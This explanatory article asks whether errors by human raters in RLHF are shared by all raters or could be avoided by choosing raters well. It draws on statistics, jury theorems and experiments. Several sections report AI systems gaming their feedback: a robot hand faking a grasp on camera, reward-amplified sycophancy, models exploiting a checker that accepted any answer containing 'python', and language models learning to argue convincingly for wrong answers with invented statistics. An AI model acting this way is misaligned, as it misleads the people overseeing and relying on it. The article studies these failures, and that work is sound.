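# Are the errors in human feedback training shared by all raters, or could a selected group avoid them?

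## How raters' mistakes enter the training of a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write down a rule for what makes an output good but people can recognise a good one, such as a helpful answer, an accurate summary or a backflip by a simulated robot. The people who judge the outputs are called raters (also annotators, labellers or evaluators). Training pushes the model towards whatever raters approve, including what they approve by mistake. Researchers disagree about how far a developer could avoid this by choosing raters more carefully, largely because they disagree about where the mistakes originate.

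### The four steps

Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. For a language model, the method works as follows.

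1. Raters compare outputs. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks which is better. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors, and the comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts.
2. Developers combine the judgements of the whole rater pool into one dataset, often with no reliable record of who made which comparison.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer the raters would prefer. It gives every answer a single number.
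4. The developers train the AI model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty that stops it from drifting too far from its starting point.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that the answer a rater prefers only has to be better than the others shown. A rater can label a pair correctly even when both answers are wrong.

The third step usually rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

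$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training starts with the raters' choices and uses the formula to find the scores that best fit them. If raters choose A in 60% of comparisons, its best-fitting lead is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

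The formula contains no term for the rater. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the formula treats all evaluators equally, whatever the quality of their judgements, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes classical RLHF as assuming that all raters share one reward function. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares several variants of the formula, including one called CrowdBT that does estimate each rater's reliability and gives unreliable raters less influence.

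Very different pools of raters can produce the same 60% preference for answer A. Every rater might be unsure, or six in ten might be sure of A and the other four just as sure of B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that the mix of raters cannot be identified from pairwise choices alone; that requires rankings of three or more answers. So if a careful minority spots a flaw that most raters miss, their choices only somewhat reduce the flawed answer's lead in the scores.

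Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that a rater has a 10% chance of answering at random, and so picks even an overwhelmingly better clip only 95% of the time. These random mistakes favour no particular sort of output, and enough comparisons will outweigh them.

### True quality, approval and score

RLHF involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. True quality is what the developer wants from the output, such as correctness. Approval is how raters judge the output. The score is the reward model's prediction of that approval. Training directly raises only the score.

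*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which raters watched flat images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object, which looked like a grasp on the screen. The raters' approval was high even though the true quality was nil. The score was also high, and it correctly predicted their approval.

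A reward model's scores can also diverge from what raters approve of. Casper and colleagues stress that a reward model can generalise badly even from correct labels, and that strong training against an imperfect score tends to exploit its flaws. Better raters will not fix these problems. The choice of raters can change the gap between approval and quality, but that gap is hard to measure because developers usually test the finished model by asking raters again. Any blind spot in the raters' judgement then affects the evaluation as well as the training.

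Raters preferred the largest version of InstructGPT to the GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. Held-out raters, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the raters who had. So the model pleased people beyond the group that trained it, which could happen because raters share good judgement or because they share the same mistakes. Separate evidence that quality rose comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests for common falsehoods, on which InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

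Training can amplify a small bias in raters' approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this effect for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, the paper divides the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the belief. If raters comparing an agreeing answer with a correcting one favour agreement on average (measured in log-odds), and the formula fits their choices, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours higher scores.

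Training can amplify a small preference among raters. Suppose the model starts out agreeing half the time, and raters favour the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, so that every agreeing answer leads by 0.41. The trained model then agrees 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10, where it almost never corrects anyone.

Real reward models score agreement above correction on only some prompts. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it for each question. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers drew more answers and kept the best-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, which were the majority. The 30–40% figure doesn't estimate how often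 raters err, because it reflects both their leanings and the reward models' own failures.

### Yudkowsky's claim and the reply to it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started much of this dispute with item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns their feedback faithfully therefore learns the errors too, because the best prediction of what a rater will say includes the rater's mistakes. Such errors are close to the opposite of the random ones in the 10% coin flip. On his account, a more capable learner makes the problem worse because it is better at working out which outputs raters overrate.

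He offers no experiment to support this, and he goes much further, concluding that perfectly maximising the rewards people assign would kill them. That conclusion needs further premises about how powerful the system is, and the claim about raters can be true without it.

In early online discussions of RLHF, people debated whether developers could avoid these mistakes by hiring better raters. One critic quoted item 20 and claimed, without giving evidence, that it holds even for raters who earn a reasonable $50 an hour. Another warned against the comforting idea that only other people fall for pleasant falsehoods. According to the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, RLHF in practice aligns a model to whatever crowd workers reward or punish.

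One participant on the forum LessWrong described raters as crowd workers who think about each task for a few seconds, and complained that researchers almost never state plainly in their papers whom they used. A researcher on OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that answered questions with citations from the web, objected that its raters usually had a degree, worked from a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial that staff checked by hand, and spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison. The critic accepted the ten-minute figure and conceded that the details were in the papers' appendices, but doubted that any of it changed the basic problem.

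Both had a point about the facts. In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors worked from a task description of one or two sentences and answered in three to five seconds, while WebGPT's raters took more than a hundred times as long. The complaint about secrecy still holds. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, and nobody outside the laboratories knows what share of the latest models' feedback comes from people rather than other AI models.

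The exchange did not settle which claim the critics were defending. The weaker claim, that raters as laboratories usually hire them make regular errors, is hard to deny and is granted in the reply about better raters. Item 20 is a lasting obstacle only if the claim is stronger, that every group a developer could assemble makes regular errors of some kind. The example of raters with a degree and ten minutes shows that raters can be much better than the caricature, but not whether their remaining errors are still regular.

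### Where the errors could come from

Some errors come from the individual rater, who may not know enough to see that a proof fails or may not be paying much attention. If other available people do not have the same fault, the error is rater-specific, and a developer can remove it by selecting them instead.

Other errors come from raters' working conditions, including their time, tools and information. Raters who saw the robot hand from one angle wrongly thought it was holding something, although at least one person who later watched the recording found it obvious that it wasn't. Casper and colleagues mention that pay per item gives raters a reason to cut corners, and that a task's goal can lead them to prefer evasive answers. Errors like these affect everyone who works under the same conditions, so in the data they look like a universal human failing. But a second camera or a better manual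 might remove them, while replacing the raters might do nothing.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could work this way. If distressing work shifts what raters reward, and a whole workforce does that work, their preferences would shift together. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but present no data from raters. Even if the hypothesis is wrong, they are right to warn that a quality check that throws out raters who disagree with their colleagues cannot catch an error the colleagues share.

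That leaves limits common to all humans. Casper and colleagues class carelessness, poor selection of raters and missing information as tractable problems. They class two others as fundamental, which means that no version of RLHF can fully solve them: people judge difficult tasks badly even with full information and ample time, and people can be misled. They cite a study in which raters with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. This is the best candidate for universal error, meaning error that every available rater makes. But it doesn't show that everyone judges equally well, since a pool that misses half the errors might contain a few people who find nearly all of them.

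The same error can have different causes. A rater may prefer a sycophantic answer because she shares the user's false belief, in which case a better-informed rater would avoid the error. She may also have written the prompt herself and be judging replies to her own opinion. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having someone else rate the replies would reduce this bias, but they did not test it. Or she may know the answer is wrong and still like it because it is supportive. If nearly everyone does this, selecting different raters would not solve the problem. Lambert leans towards this last explanation and lists sycophancy among the biases that "reflect issues within humans".

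### Disagreement that is not error

Raters often disagree. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates from three well-known RLHF projects, and the rates, measured between pairs of raters or between raters and researchers, range from 63% to 77%. Some of this disagreement is value disagreement, a difference in what people care about, rather than a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long.

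A rough test of whether a judgement is a mistake is whether the rater would take it back after learning the relevant facts. A rater who chose the longer answer because it seemed better researched, and then finds that its references are fake, made a mistake, but one who chose it because they like detail did not. Both raters clicked the same button, so their clicks don't show which choice was the mistake. Selecting raters can reduce mistakes, but where raters differ in taste, it only determines whose preferences the model learns. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their own raters and researchers.

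Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding any opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. Some ratings may therefore be neither mistakes nor expressions of the rater's values. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of raters clearly matters, but it is harder to say whether the verdicts improved, because consistent raters can still be wrong.

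### What evidence would decide it

If the errors are mostly rater-specific, some raters should do clearly better than others on gold questions, which are test items with known answers, and the same raters should stay ahead on new items. Their false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they accept as right, should be well below the pool's. A model trained on their labels should also do better on some measure of quality that doesn't rely on raters.

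If all raters share the errors, the best raters and experts will miss much the same items as everyone else. If working conditions cause the errors, the same raters will improve with more time or better tools, and replacing them will achieve little.

Selecting raters would most likely remove many errors but leave some that the whole selected group shares. How much those remaining errors affect the model depends on how strongly training optimizes for the raters' preferences. In the arithmetic above, if selection reduced the raters' lean towards agreement from 60–40 to 55–45, a model trained at β = 10 would still agree with the user's mistake 88% of the time.

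## When raters' errors cancel and when they remain

Averaging many raters' judgements removes some of their errors but leaves others unchanged. A little algebra shows which errors remain and when choosing different raters would help.

### The parts of a judgement

Suppose raters score outputs on a numerical scale. Write $q$ for an output's true quality and $y_i$ for the score that rater $i$ gives it. Then

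$$y_i = q + b + d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The average error $b$ is the difference between the whole pool's mean judgement of this output and the output's true quality. The personal deviation $d_i$ is the difference between rater $i$'s typical judgement of the output and the pool's mean. The $d_i$ average zero over the pool because they are measured from the pool's own mean. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ covers slips that would change if the same rater judged the same output again.

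If a developer averages the scores of a large pool, the $d_i$ cancel and so does the noise. What remains is $q + b$. Hiring more people of the same sort measures $q + b$ more precisely and gets no closer to $q$. If the developer instead averages over a selected group $S$, large enough for the noise to cancel, the result is

$$\bar{y}_S \approx q + b + \bar{d}_S$$

where $\bar{d}_S$ is the group's own mean deviation. So selection removes the error only if some raters deviate from the pool by about $-b$. When no available rater does, the error is universal.

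For example, an essay with invented references might deserve 3 out of 10. If seven raters don't check the references and give it 8, while three check them and give it 3, the mean score is 6.5 and the average error is 3.5. The three careful raters deviate from that average error by −3.5, so a developer who selects only them gets the right score. If all ten raters instead give the essay 6.5, the average error is still 3.5, but every selection of raters gives the same wrong score. Because the pool's average is the same in both cases, anyone who argues from regular errors in RLHF data to a flaw in human judgement as such has to rule out the first case.

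The values of $b$ and $d_i$ also vary with the kind of output. A rater who catches invented references may be fooled by bad statistics as easily as everyone else, so a selected group has to deviate in the right direction on each kind of output that matters.

In RLHF, raters usually compare answers instead of scoring them, which removes one kind of error. A rater who is harsh about everything marks both answers down equally, so the harshness doesn't affect which one they prefer. The pool's average error does damage when raters overrate one answer more than the other, as when they favour an answer that agrees with the user.

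Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply a similar decomposition to real ratings. They borrow a model from educational testing that separates an output's quality from each rater's severity, and fit it to the scores that 15 raters gave to summaries of news articles in an OpenAI project. Most raters' estimated severity was near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Correcting for severity changed the ranking of the summarisation systems. But the model measures severity only relative to the other raters, so if all 15 overrated fluent summaries, that shared error would appear in the quality estimates. The $d_i$ can therefore be estimated from ratings alone, but estimating $b$ requires information from outside the pool, such as gold questions.

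### Why a hundred raters can be worth three

Now suppose that each rater's error varies from output to output with variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two raters' errors have correlation $\rho$. The sum of $n$ errors contains $n$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of their mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

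If raters' errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), averaging five raters reduces the variance to $0.2\sigma^2$, and averaging a hundred reduces it to $0.01\sigma^2$. If $\rho = 0.3$, five raters reduce it only to $0.44\sigma^2$, and a hundred reduce it to $0.307\sigma^2$, about the same as 3.3 independent raters would. The variance never falls below $0.3\sigma^2$, however many such raters the developer adds.

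The floor comes from the average error, $b$. Two raters' errors rise and fall together because both contain $b$, which varies from output to output. If their errors share nothing else, $\rho$ is the fraction of a rater's error variance that comes from $b$, and the floor $\rho\sigma^2$ is the variance of $b$. An error that is the same on every output doesn't affect this formula, since variance measures only spread.

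At $\rho = 0.3$, five raters whose individual error variance is 30% lower do about as well as a hundred ordinary ones. But a selected group may also be more alike than the pool, for example if its members all trained in the same field. If $\rho$ rises to 0.6 within the group, averaging the five selected raters leaves an error variance of $0.48\sigma^2$, which is slightly worse than five ordinary raters at $\rho = 0.3$.

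*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the errors of nine AI models acting as judges were so correlated that the panel carried about as much information as two independent votes. In the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. The figure doesn't carry over to people, who may be more or less alike than commercial language models.

### Five raters and a majority vote

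The same thing happens with votes. Suppose five raters independently judge whether an output is right or wrong, and the majority decides. The table gives the chance that the majority is correct for three kinds of output.

| Kind of output | Each rater is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters make only careless slips | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| Fools most people | 35% | 24% | 6% |
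| Fools nearly everyone | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |

A bigger pool of raters is enough to correct errors on outputs that most people judge correctly. But when an output fools most people, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and with 101 raters the majority is right about one time in a thousand.

Selecting raters can fix the second case. A pool whose members are right 35% of the time on average might contain one person in five who is right 80% of the time, with the others right about 24% of the time. A majority vote of five raters drawn from that fifth would again be right 94% of the time.

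When an output fools nearly everyone, there are few reliable raters to select, if any. If raters in the pool are right 10% of the time on average, at most one in eight can be right 80% of the time, and only if all the others are always wrong. In a pool of 40, the size of InstructGPT's, that is at most five people. There may well be none, because every rater could have the same 10% chance of noticing the problem.

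The reward model in RLHF learns to favor the answer most raters choose, much as a vote would, though RLHF doesn't normally hold a vote on each output. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if 35% of raters choose the correct answer of a pair, the wrong answer scores 0.62 higher. More comparisons from the same pool only make the estimate of that gap more precise. With the selected raters, the correct answer scores 1.39 higher.

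### Condorcet's theorem and its conditions

The general result behind the table is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem, voters choose independently between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter has the same probability of being right. If that probability is above one half, the chance of a correct majority rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. This happens because the share of correct votes in a large group settles close to each voter's probability of being right. For the same reason, if that probability is below one half, the majority in a large group is almost sure to be wrong.

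The theorem needs a correct option. It has nothing to say about raters who differ in taste.

The independence condition in jury theorems is harder to meet than it looks, because raters who have never met can still make correlated mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that common causes affect all voters, who see the same evidence, think in the same concepts and work under the same conditions. For raters, the common cause might be a confident tone in the answer or a line in the instruction manual.

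*Bridging Dependence* (2026) uses one of several mathematical models of such dependence, in which an opinion leader influences the voters but doesn't vote. It notes that correlated errors and systematic biases can erode or even reverse the advantage of a majority. A manual could influence raters in the same way. Suppose five raters follow the manual on half of all outputs and judge independently on the other half, and that both the manual and each rater's own judgment are right 80% of the time. Each rater is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is right 87% of the time, compared with 94% if the raters always judged independently. Adding more raters can't raise that 87% above 90%.

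One way to restore independence is to consider each set of circumstances separately, as the table above does with the three kinds of output. Among outputs with the same misleading feature, knowing whether one rater was fooled may not help predict whether another will be. But the theorem's other condition, competence, must then hold for each kind of output, and people who are right on most questions can be wrong on most questions of a particular kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and gives the example of trials in which the witnesses seem honest but are lying.

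Suppose 80% of outputs invite only careless slips, 20% fool most people, and each rater is right 71% of the time overall. If the raters' votes were independent at 71% on every output, a majority of five would be right 85% of the time, and a majority of a few hundred would almost never be wrong. With this mix of outputs, a majority of five is right only 80% of the time. An enormous pool does no better, because its majority gets every ordinary output right and every misleading one wrong. A modern version of the theorem, by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, has the same kind of ceiling, in which a large majority is right only as often as the circumstances favour a correct answer.

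Condorcet also assumed that all voters are equally good. The case for selecting raters is stronger without that assumption. If a rater who is right 90% of the time is joined by two who are right 60% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time. But a majority vote of five independent raters who are each right 80% of the time is right more often than she is. Whether a few good judges outperform a crowd depends on how much better they are and whether anyone can identify them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that convenient proxies for competence, such as a university education, may mislead.

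### The objection from mislabelled images

Neural networks can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one. A rater pool is unlikely to produce labels nearly that bad. In Zack Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue about how hard it is to align AI, the more optimistic character uses this result against the argument from raters' systematic errors. She asks why biased ratings wouldn't just make a model slightly worse.

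In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks to read digits, adding up to a hundred randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. Even at a hundred to one, the trained network read over 90% of new digits correctly. A random label has a one in ten chance of being right, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, against 10 for each wrong digit.

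That tiny margin was enough because the random labels pushed the network in different directions and roughly cancelled, while the correct ones all pushed it the same way. But the network needed more correct labels as the proportion of random ones rose. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed 2,000 correct labels when random ones outnumbered them ten to one, and 10,000 at fifty to one. In the decomposition's terms, Rolnick and colleagues added a huge amount of $\varepsilon$ and no $b$.

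People who replied to the objection in the online discussion pointed to its proviso about the most common wrong label, which Rolnick and colleagues had also tested. With twenty noisy labels per correct one, they skewed the noise towards particular wrong digits. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong digit was about as common as the right one. At that point, by one commenter's reading of the chart, accuracy dropped from nearly 90% to about 50%. The experiment stopped there, but if the wrong digit became more common than the right one, a network that learns to predict the most common label would predict the wrong digit.

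Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a matching result for errors that fall evenly on all the wrong classes. With enough data, certain networks can reach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels stays below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. The limit is 90% for ten digits. It is only 50% for a comparison between two answers, which has two possible labels, so every error lands on the same wrong one. Much of the robustness in the digit experiments came from having nine wrong labels for the errors to spread over.

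The reply is right about the condition, but an output that fools most people violates it, even if raters are right most of the time overall. In the example above, raters were right 71% of the time, well above the 50% limit, yet on a fifth of the outputs most of them were wrong. A network that can recognise those outputs will learn the raters' wrong verdict on them.

A network that can't recognise the misleading outputs will tend to judge them by what it learned from the others, and could end up more accurate than the people who trained it. The objection therefore has some force, because a regular error passes into the model only if the model can learn the regularity. Yudkowsky asserts that it can when he calls raters' errors "compactly describable" in item 20.

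Evidence on human labels mostly supports him here. In the digit experiments, the noise could depend only on which digit an image showed. People's mistakes are less arbitrary. In *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, Lim, Larson and Leach studied photographs that people had mislabelled and found that the troublesome ones can form tight clusters of similar images. They also report that human errors often harm a network more than artificial ones do. However, this evidence comes from photographs, where mistakes are simpler than in judging a long answer.

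Errors well short of a majority can do damage whenever the score depends on both correctness and something else. One defender of the objection argued that mislabelling a digit often, but less than half the time, is also a regular error, and that it did the networks little harm. Someone in the thread replied that these tests count only the network's top guess. If a fifth of the 1s are labelled 7, a well-trained network should still guess 1, but it will also give 7 a probability of about 20%. This matters more in RLHF, because the reward model's scores depend on the probabilities. If raters' mistakes on some kind of comparison rise from 5% to 40%, the correct answer still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 2.94 to 0.41. A wrong answer that is a little longer or friendlier could then overtake it.

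### What happens when the reward itself is wrong

Several recent experiments test the reply more directly, though with automatic checkers instead of human raters. They use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and the model trains on the results. The experimenters can deliberately corrupt these results and still know which answers are correct.

The 50% limit also appears with random errors. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) compare the share of right answers that the checker accepts with the share of wrong answers that it accepts. They find that the model learns when the first share is larger, and that random errors then mainly slow it down. When the second share is larger, the model gets steadily worse. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write short Python programs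 while randomly reversing the verdicts on whole batches of answers. Performance stayed within about one percentage point of normal with up to 20% of batches reversed and within about two points at 30%, then dropped substantially from 40%. The estimates are imprecise enough that the true losses could be somewhat larger. The researchers also drew new random errors each time the model saw a problem, and they state that this doesn't model a checker with persistent blind spots.

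Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on decimal sums using a checker with such blind spots built in. In one version, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models began to write imitation computer code with an arbitrary number as its result, and unlearned the arithmetic. According to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly still did the sums properly after saying it, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%.

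These collapses can start from a very low error rate, whereas in the reply about images, the wrong label had to be as common as the right one from the outset. An image dataset stays the same throughout training, but in reinforcement learning the model produces the outputs that the checker judges. If a rare kind of wrong answer reliably earns approval, the model learns to produce it often. Rejecting correct answers did less harm. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and reached a similar final accuracy a little later. This suggests that human raters approving wrong answers is a bigger concern than their rejecting good ones.

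Persistent errors aren't always so destructive. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that earlier studies injected their errors artificially, and instead examines the mistakes in a set of software tests that developers use. Gupta and Joshi summarise one experiment with leaky tests in which the errors inflated the reward during training by about 8 points but had almost no effect on accuracy on new problems.

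According to Egashira and colleagues, whether an error is harmless or ruinous depends on how often the model already produces whatever triggers it and how much better those outputs score than its other ones. Gupta and Joshi report that a trigger that worked only half the time raised the score too little for the model to learn it. If the same holds for human raters, a selected group would only have to catch a trick often enough that honest answers earn more approval.

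## Errors that most raters make

A wrong answer does little harm if only a few raters approve it, so it matters how many raters make each mistake. Most studies report only averages, which don't show whether all raters share a weakness or some have a severe one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) also checked each rater individually in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

### An experiment on misled raters

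Wen and colleagues trained two small language models, of about 7 billion parameters each, and had people judge their outputs from before and after the training. One model answered questions about passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. The other model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a collection of coding challenges. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem, and problems have 34 tests on average.

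The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, each with its own reward model. They trained the first reward model on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, made with no time limit. They trained the second on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter prompts and compare two models' replies. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they simulated one. People in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the simulation rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

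The readers were 35 Upwork freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per item. The programmers were ten computer science or electronic engineering students, who had ten minutes per item and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing which version of the model produced them. Correct verdicts paid more, with readers earning $3 for a right one and $1.50 for a wrong one.

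| Training signal | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after | Raters whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

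Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. In the first case, the readers ended up less accurate than random guessing. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so the rise in those rates doesn't come from the two versions failing on different questions.

After training, the readers recognised a wrong answer as wrong only 30–35% of the time. In the earlier arithmetic, at about this rate, adding more independent raters makes the majority less accurate.

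The raters' comments suggest what fooled them. The untrained reading model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. The trained one argued consistently for its wrong answer and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics that one reader cited as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which led the students to rely on tests. One of its programs passed all four tests that a student wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the APPS benchmark.

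The researchers also trained models with correctness as the reward. Those models did get better at the tasks, and the false positive rate rose much less. So the flawed reward seems to have produced the misleading outputs, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### How many of the raters it misled

Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate on the two versions of a model to check whether a few gullible people accounted for the rise in the averages. The error rate rose for about three-quarters of the readers and nine of the ten programmers. If training had no effect, an average rise this large would appear by chance about 3 times in 1,000 for the readers and about 5 times in 100 for the programmers. The programming result is therefore much less certain, even though the error rate rose for a larger share of the programmers.

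The remaining quarter of the readers may just have been lucky, so their results are weak evidence that a selected group could avoid these errors. If the 250 questions were divided evenly among the 35 readers, each person judged about seven outputs from each version (more if several people judged the same output). With seven outputs, a single verdict changes a reader's error rate by 14 points. Even if every reader's true error rate rose from 43% to 58%, 38% of them would show no rise in a sample that small, which is more than the 29% in the experiment.

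The programming data suggest that people often erred on the same outputs, which a rise in nearly everyone's error rate does not show by itself. Two people's ratings of the same program correlated at 0.63, while people's ratings correlated with the program's correctness at only 0.49. If correctness were the only thing linking two people's ratings, they would correlate at 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The students must have been responding to something else as well. Passing the two easiest tests is a good candidate, since it correlated with their ratings at 0.59. Some of this extra agreement may be reasonable, because two people can both think well of a program that fails one test in 34, but averaging ratings would not remove it.

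The raters had already been through some screening. Wen and colleagues originally hired 45 readers and 20 programmers and gave each of them ten practice items. They then dismissed readers with very low accuracy, especially those who blindly agreed with the model, and programmers who cheated or were very careless. The remaining raters still accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained on human feedback. But ten items are a crude filter, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare people of different ability. Their experiment shows that most members of a lightly screened group were vulnerable, but not how vulnerable the best tenth of a large pool would be.

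### The dispute over the training

The main follow-up, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, concerns the models' training, not the raters. The critique is based on the experiment's code and a partial repeat of the experiment. The critics found that the reading model received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage during training. They used GPT-4o to check these fragments, and it classified 86–88% as lacking enough information to answer the questions.

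The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When the critics reran the original training, their models chose the same letter, whether A or B, about 98% of the time.

The critics then fixed the version that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read it all, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the other two versions or the study with human raters.

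According to ICLR Blogposts, Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out deliberately, since real raters also judge with limited information. The critics answer that the paper never mentions the missing information, and that a developer would normally treat it as a serious bug. They seem right that the reading results are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. The criticism applies less to the programming result, although that training also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code.

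The dispute over how the model came to write persuasive wrong answers matters less for the choice of raters. The readers accepted about two-thirds of those answers even though they had the passage in front of them. Raters would have the same weakness if a developer's training went wrong for some other reason.

Given the critique, we can conclude very little from the untimed verdicts about what raters can do with both unlimited time and the full text. A reward model trained on these verdicts still led to a model that misled people, which might suggest that more time doesn't help raters. But Wen's first author told the critics that the people who gave the verdicts hadn't seen the full text of the story either. They had other aids, such as a tool that checked quotations, but the reward model had none of these.

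### Confident answers

Wen and colleagues' models learned to sound right, and other researchers have tried to find out which features make an answer sound right. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, first studied what an overall quality score captures. One group of paid participants rated 900 outputs on a scale of 1 to 5, and another group marked the same outputs for ten kinds of error. The researchers estimated that refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered it much less.

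Hosking and colleagues planted answers that belonged to a different question, and participants rated them below the genuine answers over 97% of the time, so inattention doesn't explain these errors. But the participants also marked the planted answers as less factual, though they were told to judge facts independently of the question. Once they had decided an answer was bad, they seem to have become more likely to find other faults in it.

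In a second experiment, the researchers instructed models to write in a cautious or an authoritative tone, or in simple or complex language, and collected participants' judgements on 1,500 outputs. To estimate which errors were really present, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error. The participants missed factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers' check found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with the overall quality score at 0.68. Part of that correlation may be legitimate, since a confident tone can be justified when an answer is good.

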